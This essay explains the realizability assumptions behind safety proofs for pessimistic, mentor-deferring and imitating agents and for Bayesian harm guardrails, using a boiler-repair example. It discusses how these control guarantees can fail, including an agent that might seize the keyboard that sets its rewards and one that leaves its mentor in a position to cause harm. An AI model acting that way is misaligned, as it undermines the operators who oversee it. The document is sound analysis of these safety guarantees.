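# Realizability assumptions behind the guarantees of pessimistic and mentor-deferring agents

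## What does it mean for the truth to be among an agent's hypotheses?

Realizability is the assumption that the process generating a learner's data is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. Statisticians and machine-learning theorists make this assumption routinely, often just for convenience. It matters more in several AI safety papers that describe idealized agents and prove that they will probably not cause certain kinds of harm. Some of these agents plan for the worst case among the explanations they find plausible, and some hand control to a trusted person when those explanations conflict. The proofs assume that the true explanation is among the agent's hypotheses.

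### An agent that learns by Bayes' rule

In this literature, an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action and then receives an observation, usually with a reward, a number it tries to accumulate. The history, h, is the record of everything so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history. A world-model, ν, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let these probabilities depend on the entire history, so the laws of the world may change over time and no situation has to recur.

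The hypothesis class, M, is the set of models to which the agent gives any probability at all before it sees data. Write w(ν) for that prior probability and ν(h) for the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of ν after the data:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / [the sum of w(ν′) · ν′(h) over every ν′ in M]

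Suppose a trainee heating engineer is looking at a boiler that keeps cutting out, and she can think of three causes. She gives probability 0.6 to a faulty thermostat, 0.3 to low water pressure and 0.1 to a blocked flue, the pipe that carries exhaust gas out of the house. Then she watches the boiler run for two minutes and cut out. Suppose a faulty thermostat or low pressure would each produce this with probability 0.2, and a blocked flue with probability 0.8. Multiplying these by her initial probabilities gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives posteriors of about 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31, so the probability of a blocked flue has roughly tripled.

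She could restart the boiler. Under two of her explanations that does no harm, but under the third it may fill the house with carbon monoxide. Because her plausible explanations disagree about restarting it, she rings her supervisor and lets him choose. This is called deferring, or querying, and the supervisor is the mentor. In imitation learning, where the agent's whole aim is to act as someone else would, the mentor is called the demonstrator. If the supervisor doesn't answer, she can fall back on pessimism, which means finding the worst result of each action across her plausible explanations and choosing the action whose worst result is best. She leaves the boiler off, since a cold evening for the family is better than a risk of carbon monoxide poisoning.

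An agent can't always learn by trial and error, because it can't recover from some mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces the agent's regret (its shortfall in reward against the best policy) to grow in proportion to time. When there may be traps, no learner can guarantee slower-growing regret without a further assumption, even if it has only finitely many environments to tell apart. Kosoy addresses this by letting the agent ask for help.

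*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the case for pessimism with a committee of wise people. Their theories all fit the data equally well, and one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. But the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's estimate, so anyone who acts on the highest estimate has an upper bound on the true risk. The argument is sound, but it depends entirely on the committee including the correct member.

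### Having a seat, and nearly having one

Let μ be the true environment. Realizability means that μ belongs to M, so its prior weight w(μ) is above zero. The size of w(μ) also matters, because the safety bounds for these agents weaken as it shrinks, and a designer who doesn't know the true environment can't look up its weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) face this problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator's caution setting should be a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight on the demonstrator's true policy, and they say the programmers will have to estimate that weight.

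Game theorists say that a prior with this property has a "grain of truth". The property is much harder to secure in games, where the environment contains other reasoners who are modelling the agent in turn, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the assumption may even be inconsistent there. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a class in which Bayesian agents of equal power can each have a grain of truth about a world containing the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the property to show that agents come to predict themselves and one another, but describes it as "a very powerful one" to assume.

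When no hypothesis in the class is the truth, the class is misspecified. The natural next question is how far off the nearest hypothesis is, and the usual yardstick is the KL divergence (also called relative entropy). For a single observation x it is

KL(μ ‖ ν) = the sum over x of μ(x) · ln[μ(x) / ν(x)],

the average log-likelihood per observation that ν loses compared with the truth. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

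Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the agent's hypothesis class contains only a 50% coin and a 60% coin. The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.082 for the first and 0.022 for the second, so the 60% coin is the best approximation in the class. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from one fixed distribution, the log-odds of the truth over a rival grow on average by the rival's KL divergence at each observation. If the truth is absent, the posterior instead concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from it. The gap between the two coins is about 0.061 per flip, so after 100 flips an agent that began with even odds will typically favour the 60% coin by about 430 to 1, even though that hypothesis is false.

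A hypothesis that differs from the truth can still be good enough, since 60% is close to 70% for many purposes. Approximate realizability is the weaker assumption that some hypothesis in the class is close to the truth by a stated measure, though none equals it. The choice of measure matters. A model of boilers might predict every pressure reading to three decimal places but predict carbon monoxide very badly, and it would still count as close to the truth if the measure averaged error over only the pressure readings.

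### The world, the mentor and the meaning of harm

"The truth" covers at least three objects in these papers, and an agent can have one of them in its class while missing another.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in their pessimistic agent's class of environment models. For their performance results, they also assume that the mentor's actual policy is in a second class, of mentor-models. The agent needs both classes because it decides whether to defer partly by estimating how much reward the mentor would collect.

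The imitator of Cohen and colleagues needs only the mentor's policy to be among its hypotheses. It has to predict only what the mentor would do next, not what the world will do, so the environment can be anything. This removes a large assumption, but it may not remove much of the difficulty when the mentor is human, because whatever produces a person's choices over a lifetime of unrepeated situations is also complex.

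Harm is the least obvious of the three. In the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which blocks actions that look too risky, harm is a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the theory, so each theory includes an interpretation of harm as well as an account of how the world works. They describe two theories that differ only in that one counts harm when it occurs and the other when the recording system registers it. As long as the recording works, both theories predict exactly the same data, and the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Our trainee might likewise take "dangerous" to mean that the carbon monoxide alarm is sounding, an interpretation that fails only when an alarm doesn't work, for example because its battery is dead. More data from houses with working alarms won't teach her the difference. The correct meaning has to be among her hypotheses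 from the start, and she has to keep taking it seriously even though nothing she sees favours it.

### What the probabilities leave out

Now suppose the boiler's actual fault is a cracked heat exchanger, which the trainee has never heard of. Her posteriors are still 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31, which necessarily sum to one.

The problem is worse when the evidence is strange. Suppose the two-minute failure had probabilities of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.008 under her three explanations, a hundredth of the earlier figures. Any experienced engineer would conclude that something else was going on. Bayes' rule still gives 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31, because dividing by the sum cancels any factor the hypotheses share, including how badly they all fit. The sum does reflect the bad fit, and someone could monitor it separately, but the posterior doesn't retain that information.

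This follows from a premise that Hutter (2007) states explicitly in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive and complete. Because they are complete, no probability is left for "none of these". The trainee could try to add "something else" as a fourth entry, but to update it she would have to say how probable a two-minute failure is given something else, and she could only do that for a specific explanation.

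An agent's probabilities express its uncertainty about which of its listed hypotheses is right, but not the possibility that the right hypothesis is missing from the list. The cautious agents in this literature measure their epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge, by how much plausible hypotheses disagree. Disagreement is low when the agent understands the situation, but also when every hypothesis shares the same mistake. For example, if all three of the trainee's explanations imply that opening the casing is safe, she opens it without ringing anyone.

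### Why theorists assume it anyway

Realizability guarantees a lot, and the proof is short. Let ξ(h) be the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give to the history h. This is the agent's own overall prediction. The truth μ contributes the term w(μ) · μ(h) to that average, and no term is negative, so ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h) for every history, however long.

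If the world has no randomness, μ gives probability one to what actually occurs, so ξ(h) can never drop below w(μ). But every time the agent gives the next observation a probability under one, ξ(h) shrinks by that factor. This limits the agent's total surprise over its entire future, and once ξ(h) is close to w(μ), its predictions have to be nearly perfect. The same reasoning covers random worlds, where Hutter shows that the expected KL divergence between the true predictions and the agent's, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w(μ)). Because this sum is finite, the errors shrink toward zero.

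Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses this budget to show that the expected number of times a predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w(μ))/ε². With a million equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, the bound is about 1,380 errors larger than 0.1, even over an infinite sequence. With a trillion hypotheses, it is about 2,760. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of equally weighted hypotheses, which is a decent argument for making the class enormous and hoping that it contains the truth.

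The safety proofs directly use a companion result about the posterior. Bengio and colleagues state that if the truth has positive prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05, for example, a true hypothesis that starts at 0.01 has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005. This holds because the expected next value of one divided by the posterior is never higher than its current value, so the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. Misleading observations can lower the truth's rank for a while, but an agent that takes enough hypotheses seriously will probably keep the truth among them.

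All of this convergence happens along the history that the agent actually experiences. Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of their agent's leading models come to match the true environment on what will follow from the agent's own behaviour. The models' predictions about what would follow from different behaviour may stay wrong indefinitely. *Exploration Potential* (2016) makes the same distinction: a learner can come to predict the value of the policy it follows without its model converging to the truth, and without learning the value of the best policy. For example, a trainee who always leaves suspicious boilers off will learn to predict what happens when they are off, but may never learn what would happen if they were turned on. This matters more for cautious agents than for most others, because being cautious largely means leaving things untried.

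Cohen and Hutter suggest that a class containing every world-model a computer program can, roughly speaking, approximate would be large enough to make the assumption "innocuous". *Embedded Agency* argues that the assumption fails for an agent that is part of the world it models. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold an exact model of everything, including itself, and the real world is missing from its hypothesis space.

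One guarantee survives even when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. The inequality behind the convergence proof holds for every hypothesis in the class, true or false, so the agent's total log-loss in prediction never exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by more than ln(1/w(ν)). The agent therefore predicts nearly as well as the best of its wrong models. But *Embedded Agency* notes that the posterior can still oscillate forever, the probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes can all be bad. The pessimistic agent and its relatives must avoid disasters as well as predict, and they use those probabilities to decide when to ask for help, so their safety guarantees may not hold without a true hypothesis in the class.

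## What is the pessimistic agent guaranteed to do?

Cohen and Hutter prove that their pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor would, while asking for help less and less. They also prove that if the designer makes the agent pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one that nobody has described to it. Both guarantees depend on the truth being in the hypothesis class, though the two proofs use this assumption differently. The agent's computations are intractable for any rich hypothesis class, so practical systems could at best approximate it.

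### Planning for the worst plausible case

A number β between 0 and 1 sets the agent's pessimism. At each step the agent adds world-models to a "top set", in decreasing order of posterior probability, until their combined posterior exceeds β. The trainee with the faulty boiler ended with posteriors of about 0.46 for the thermostat, 0.31 for a blocked flue and 0.23 for low water pressure. With β = 0.4, her top set would contain only the thermostat. With β = 0.6 it would also contain the flue, and with β = 0.8 it would contain all three.

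To compare plans, the agent scores each policy in each model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. From the current history onward, the value of policy π in model ν is

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) · the expected value of [r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …] under π and ν,

where r₀ is the next reward and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value in any model in the top set, and the agent plans with the policy that makes this as high as possible:

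π^β = the policy π that maximizes [the minimum of V(π, ν) over every ν in the top set]

Suppose restarting the boiler is worth 0.9 if the thermostat or the pressure is at fault and 0 if the flue is blocked, while leaving it off is worth 0.4 in every case. An ordinary Bayesian averages over all three explanations, values restarting at about 0.62, and restarts. A pessimist with β = 0.4 considers only the thermostat and also restarts. With β = 0.6, the blocked flue enters the top set and the pessimistic value of restarting drops to 0, so the trainee leaves the boiler off.

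Earlier researchers had tried planning for the worst possible outcome, but Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least probable models, so a far-fetched disaster can't make it reject every plan.

### When the agent hands over control

Worst-case planning discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the mentor has to supply the exploration. The agent updates its mentor-models, which form the class P, only on steps when the mentor acted. To decide whether to defer, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, in proportion to their posteriors, and works out X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. It compares X with Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy, after adding some random noise Z to Y. The agent defers if

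X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

The noise is always positive, but it can be arbitrarily small and sometimes exceeds 1, as with a uniform draw between 0 and 2. Suppose the trainee's sampled models imply that her supervisor would test the flue first and achieve a value of 0.8, while her own pessimistic value is 0.4. She calls him if the noise is below the difference of 0.4, which has a probability of 0.2 under that uniform draw.

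Under this rule, the agent defers based on how much better the mentor might do, and danger matters only indirectly. A top model that predicts disaster lowers Y, which widens the gap and makes deferring more likely. The agent also always defers when Y = 0, which happens when every policy looks as bad as possible in some top model.

The designer has to promise that real rewards will never fall below some small positive number, so that the agent encounters a reward of zero only in its models. Its top models come to predict its actual rewards, and Y eventually stays above zero. In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen noted that breaking this promise would undermine the performance results but not the safety results.

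### Catching up with the mentor

The performance proof starts from the convergence of the agent's top models to the truth. Cohen and Hutter measure this convergence by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any future event, however remote. With probability one, the distance from the truth shrinks to zero for every model in the top set. They call this the merging of top opinions, after a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

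Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) had already shown that each model either merges with the truth or loses all its posterior probability. When the class is infinite, this result alone doesn't stop the top set from repeatedly admitting new models that haven't merged yet. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the long-run posteriors add up to one, so probability can't keep moving to new models. After some point, the top set contains only models from a fixed, finite collection, all of which merge with the truth.

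The agent's overall prediction, ξ, assigns probability zero to the set of histories in which the posteriors never converge. Since ξ is at least w(μ) times the true probability, and realizability makes w(μ) positive, the true probability of this set is also zero. If the true environment had zero weight, the agent could encounter a history that it considered impossible.

Merging only covers what follows from the agent's own behaviour, so a further argument must show that the agent learns what the mentor's behaviour would achieve. Suppose the mentor's policy would beat the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The posteriors of the true environment and the true mentor policy both stay above some positive constant, so at each of these steps the agent has at least some fixed positive chance of sampling both and deferring. By deferring repeatedly, it learns what follows from one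 mentor-led step, then from two in a row, and so on.

Once the agent's top models accurately predict the next k steps of the mentor's behaviour, any advantage the mentor has must come from later steps, because the agent would have found the same earlier rewards in its own planning. This holds for every k. But rewards more than k steps away are worth at most γ^k in total, which is less than 0.0001 when γ = 0.99 and k = 1,000. The mentor therefore can't keep outperforming the agent by any fixed margin.

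It follows that the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time. The probability of deferring also goes to zero, since the agent defers mainly when the mentor seems likely to do better. Both results assume that μ is in M and that the mentor's policy, π^m, is in P.

These results are weaker than they may sound. They concern only the limit, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that they come with no rate of convergence. Nor does a vanishing probability of deferring mean that the agent ever stops asking. If the probability at step t were 1/t, for example, it would go on asking forever. (A summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the number of queries as finite, which is more than the paper proves.)

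The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already ruined its chances of earning much reward, the mentor would start with the same poor chances, and the agent could match him while both earned very little. So the performance result doesn't protect against an early, irreversible mistake.

### Never being the first to cause an event

In the safety theorem, an event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the latest action completes one of them. E could be "someone opens the gas valve while the casing is off" or, from Cohen's post, "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The designer needs only a limit on how much computation it would take to recognize the event, and nobody has to define the event for the agent.

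Theorem 11 of Cohen and Hutter covers the agent's whole lifetime:

P(the agent never takes the action that first makes E happen) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, the bound approaches certainty, and if E happens at all, it is probably because the mentor chose the action. Cohen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, states that for any given novel event that the mentor would never cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid causing it. The designer has to choose β with the event in mind, because no β below 1 is enough for every event.

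The proof relies on a false world-model, μ_E, which matches the true environment exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If μ_E is in the top set, any policy whose next action causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers any other policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, Y is zero and the agent defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E, so it is safe as long as μ_E stays in the top set until E happens.

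That requires μ_E to be in the hypothesis class, which goes beyond ordinary realizability. The class must contain the truth and a modified copy of it for every event the designer wants to prevent. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by defining the class through a limit on how much computation its models can use. For example, it might contain every world-model that a program can run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. A program for μ_E can run the program for μ, check at each step whether E has happened, and switch to zero reward if it has. If both the true model and the check run in polynomial time, so does the combination, and μ_E is in the class. Any other class that is closed under this kind of modification would also work.

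Until E happens, the true environment μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their posteriors by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at the theorem's constant, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ). If c_E is 0.01, the posterior of μ_E is one hundredth of the posterior of μ. The models outside the top set together have less than 1 − β of the posterior, so μ_E is in the top set whenever c_E times the posterior of μ exceeds 1 − β. It can drop out only if the posterior of μ falls very low.

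The guarantee for an event E ends once E has a precedent. If the mentor causes E and a positive reward follows, the data contradict μ_E, its posterior becomes zero, and μ_E no longer stops the agent from causing E again. For example, if the supervisor once opens a gas valve with the casing off in an empty workshop and a positive reward follows, the trainee's μ_E for that event has zero posterior. "Opening the valve with the casing off in an occupied house" is still unprecedented, but narrower events take longer to describe and usually have a smaller c_E.

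### Why the truth keeps enough probability

The last part of the proof needs the bound that Bengio and colleagues also use for their guardrail, by which the truth's posterior will probably never fall far below its prior. The bound holds because one divided by that posterior is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter had used the same step for an earlier agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). By Bayes' rule,

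1 / w(μ | h) = ξ(h) / [w(μ) · μ(h)].

When a new observation x arrives, the numerator of ξ(h)/μ(h) becomes ξ(hx), and the denominator is multiplied by μ(x | h). The expected value of the new ratio weights each possible result by the true probability of x, which is also μ(x | h), so the two factors cancel. This leaves μ(h) in the denominator and the sum of ξ(hx) over all possible observations in the numerator. That sum equals ξ(h) because the agent's predictions add up to one.

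For example, say a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and an agent gives probability 0.5 to this true hypothesis and 0.5 to the coin being fair. One divided by the true hypothesis's posterior probability starts at 2, then falls to 1.625 after heads or rises to 3.5 after tails. Heads has probability 0.8 and tails 0.2, so the average after one flip is still 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2.

Cohen and Hutter explain the next step in terms of betting. If the quantity were the price of a share, and it had more than a 1/c chance of ever rising c-fold, an investor could buy now, sell if it rose that far, and profit on average. But nobody can profit on average from a price whose expected change is always zero. So the chance that the truth's posterior ever falls to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c. Choosing c = c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β) gives Theorem 11.

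The cancellation works only because μ, the model whose posterior we are tracking, also generates the data. w(μ) must also be positive, or the expression is undefined. The argument holds whatever policy the agent follows.

This proof doesn't use the mentor's policy, so it doesn't need the assumption that π^m is in P, which Cohen and Hutter state before all their results about the agent. An agent with a badly wrong model of its mentor may ask for help at the wrong times and collect less reward, but the same safety bound holds.

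The proof gives slightly more than the theorem states. The guarantee can fail only if the truth's posterior falls too far, and if it doesn't, the guarantee holds for every event whose c_E is at least a given size. So if the chance of failure is 1% for one such event, the chance of failure for any of them is also 1%, and nobody needs to list the catastrophes in advance. The agent also avoids harmless and useful novelties just as firmly, because nothing in μ_E depends on whether E is bad.

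### How much pessimism it takes

Suppose the prior weight on the truth is one in a million, c_E is 0.01, and the designer will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most

0.01 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The top set must cover all but one ten-billionth of the posterior. With β = 0.99, the formula guarantees nothing, because its lower bound on the probability of success is −999,999.

Even this example assumes an event that is easy to specify. Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, so a c_E of 0.01 allows fewer than seven extra bits. An event that takes 50 extra bits to specify would have a c_E of about 10⁻¹⁵, and 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻²³. The description of an event like "everyone is probably about to be dead" might be short if the true model already contains the right concepts, but nobody knows how short.

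Cohen and Hutter reply that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it appears. The mentor could choose the first N actions, and the agent could then adopt its posterior as a new prior. By then the data might have eliminated most of the false models. If the weight on the true model reached one half, the first calculation would allow 1 − β to be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 500,000 times the earlier limit.

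This is a good reply about w(μ), although they don't say how large N would have to be. It doesn't help with c_E. A mentor who avoids E produces no data that could separate μ_E from μ, so a million mentor-led steps leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. With the 50-bit event, 1 − β would still have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. For the same reason, the truth's posterior can't reach one, because the false copies for every unprecedented event keep their weight relative to the truth. If the truth starts with a weight of zero, its posterior stays at zero however long the mentor acts.

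Such a pessimistic agent might be useless. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent with a rich hypothesis class would do better than people at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That seems plausible, but 99% is far below the pessimism that the theorem above requires. Cohen concedes in his post that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where anyone could be confident of its safety.

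He also expects much less pessimism to be enough for the behaviour he most wants. Suppose operators in Oxford type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one model, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another it depends on which keys someone presses. An agent that believed the second might try to seize the keyboard. If the top set contains both models, the pessimistic value of seizing it is no higher than the first model's prediction, which is presumably low. But the model about keys may well be the true one, so a plausible but false model is again protecting the operators. Realizability alone doesn't guarantee that this false model is in the class with enough weight.

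In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen writes that the agent can't act if it can find a plausible story in which every action ends badly, but that more training data can show that some courses of action turn out fine. He also suggests making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie. He thinks an agent that was still too cautious would at least fail gracefully.

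### A mentor who flips coins

Theorem 11 has a corollary about actions the mentor would never take. Let E be the event that someone takes such an action. The mentor never causes E, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause E before the mentor does, so E probably never happens. The corollary requires a program that can recognize, within the allowed computing time, which actions the mentor would never take. For a human mentor, such a program may be very long, which would make c_E tiny.

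The agent does not necessarily become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a simple counterexample in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. They prove that, at every β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by a fixed margin. An observer deciding between a fair coin and a slightly biased one will therefore become 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. If the mentor made every choice, this would happen only with some small probability.

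The agent has learned to do better than its mentor, which is good news in one respect. But "the observer becomes 99% certain" is an unprecedented event that a program can easily recognize, so by Theorem 11 a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. Both results can hold only if the mentor probably makes the flip that takes the observer to 99%. The agent's choices bring the observer close to that point, and then the agent defers and the mentor flips heads, as he might have done at any time.

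The designer therefore has to trust the mentor to avoid causing a catastrophe both when he works alone and when he acts from situations the agent has left him in. The trainee might harmlessly loosen one fitting after another until her supervisor turns a valve in the usual way and fills the house with gas.

Cohen's post has a partial answer. "The agent takes an action that will eventually cause E with at least probability p" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the agent takes the action. The theorem therefore applies to it if recognizing it takes little enough computation. But recognizing it means predicting the consequences of the action, which may take much more computation than recognizing E. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their newer agent, whose mentors also have to take over after whatever other policies have done.

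## Which other cautious agents rest on the same assumption?

The pessimistic agent chose heads too often because it was trying to collect more reward than its mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that only copies the mentor, so it has no such incentive. Bengio and colleagues designed a filter that blocks another agent's risky actions. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that pursues reward but acts alone only when it thinks its advisor might have done the same. The proofs for all three designs require the truth to be in the hypothesis class.

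### An agent that copies its mentor

Earlier theorems about imitation learning covered tasks that restart, so mistakes in one attempt don't carry over to the next. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a single lifetime with no restarts, so their imitator has to keep learning while it acts.

The imitator has a posterior over models of the demonstrator and updates it only when the demonstrator acts. It ranks the models by posterior, and its top set contains each model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α admits more models and makes the imitator more cautious, which is the opposite of how β affects the pessimistic agent.

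The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability that any top model assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose the trainee has two plausible models of what her supervisor does with a boiler that keeps cutting out:

| | Test the flue | Check the pressure | Replace the thermostat | Ring the supervisor |
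|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the supervisor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| Second model of the supervisor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| What the trainee does | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

She never replaces the thermostat on her own initiative, because one plausible model implies that he never would. If the second model is true, he tests the flue half the times she rings him, so the total probability of a flue test is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. That is 1.2 times the probability if he handled the boiler himself.

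The same calculation works for any action. When the true policy is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Querying adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, where θ is the probability of querying. So the imitator makes no action more than 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator would. If the true policy is not in the top set, this limit no longer applies.

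### What the imitator's theorems promise

The paper's first assumption is that the demonstrator's policy, π^d, is in the class. Theorem 2 then states that

P(π^d is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w(π^d).

A model whose posterior is at least α is always in the top set. By the same martingale bound, the probability that the true model's posterior ever falls below α is at most α/w(π^d).

Theorem 1 limits the querying. If θ_t is the probability of querying at step t and A is the number of available actions, then

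the expected value of [θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ A · (24/w(π^d) + 12) / α³.

Since the sum of the cubes of θ_t is finite, the imitator can't keep querying at any fixed rate, but it may never stop querying, like the pessimistic agent. For example, if θ_t were 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

Theorem 5 concerns bad events. It requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let p be the probability that an event B happens within t steps if the demonstrator makes every choice, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. When the imitator is running,

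P(B happens, and π^d is always in the top set) ≤ t²s / (3 · ln[R / ln(1 + R)])³, where R = (t²s/p)^(1/3) / 3.

An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, since for very small p it is roughly t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/p). If the demonstrator would never cause the event, p and the bound are both zero. This case also follows directly from the lowest-probability rule, since any action with zero probability under the true model also has zero probability under the imitator.

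### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the demonstrator makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The probability of "yes" on each is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With twelve such probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's true preferences do.

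With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It queried the demonstrator 487 ± 53 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried the demonstrator on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests per run.

The imitator was very cautious about the other requests. At step 1,000 of one run, its leading model gave a particular recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.22. The imitator instead used 0.11, the probability from another model that was about four million times less probable than the leading one but still in the top set.

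These results are far better than the theorems guarantee. With a uniform prior over the 531,441 models and 17 possible actions (including doing nothing), Theorem 1 bounds the sum of cubes at about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length because no term is above one. Raising α to a hundredth of the prior weight on the true model would still leave a bound of about 3 × 10³¹.

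Theorem 5 has the same problem. To guarantee that an event has at most a 1% chance in this example, p would have to be below one divided by a number with about 10²⁰ digits. In practice, the theorem therefore covers only events that the demonstrator would essentially never cause. Theorem 2 does much better, limiting the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set to about five in a billion.

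Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest Cohen and Hutter's remedy for the pessimistic agent, an initial period in which only the demonstrator acts. If half the models confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. But if one rival differs from the true model at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, each step eliminates only one rival, and the true model gains very little weight.

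The true demonstrator was always one of the 531,441 models, so the example doesn't test realizability. Cohen and colleagues write that in many contexts the assumption is "infeasible", because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly. They think the imitator would plausibly still make certain bad events unlikely if the best approximation in its class did, but they don't prove this. Whether it would may depend on how long the imitator runs. If the demonstrator would never take some action but every top model gives it a probability of 0.0001 at each step, the imitator would take it about three times in 32,768 steps.

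### A filter for risky actions

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail checks actions that another agent proposes. It estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C. The developer doesn't have to write down what counts as harm, but does need some process that produces data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They first released the paper in 2024 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

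They prove two main bounds on harm, one of which covers observations drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose the trainee thinks restarting the boiler has a 0.9 chance of causing harm if the flue is blocked and 0.01 otherwise. Her posteriors are 0.46 for the thermostat, 0.31 for the flue and 0.23 for the pressure, so the products are about 0.005, 0.279 and 0.002. She therefore uses the flue's estimate of 0.9, whereas the posterior-weighted average is only 0.29.

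After enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. With independent data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, provided that it has positive prior weight and that no two theories predict exactly the same data. If another theory has a larger product of posterior and harm probability despite its lower posterior, it must give harm a higher probability. Nobody knows in advance how many observations are enough, and the guarantee doesn't cover the period before that.

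The other bound applies when observations depend on what came before, as they do for any agent whose actions change its circumstances. It uses the same kind of top set as the imitator. If α is below δ times the prior weight on the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

the true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any theory in the top set gives.

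With α = 0.5, the trainee's top set contains only the thermostat, and she estimates the harm from restarting at 0.01. Lowering α to 0.3 adds the blocked flue to the set and raises her estimate to 0.9.

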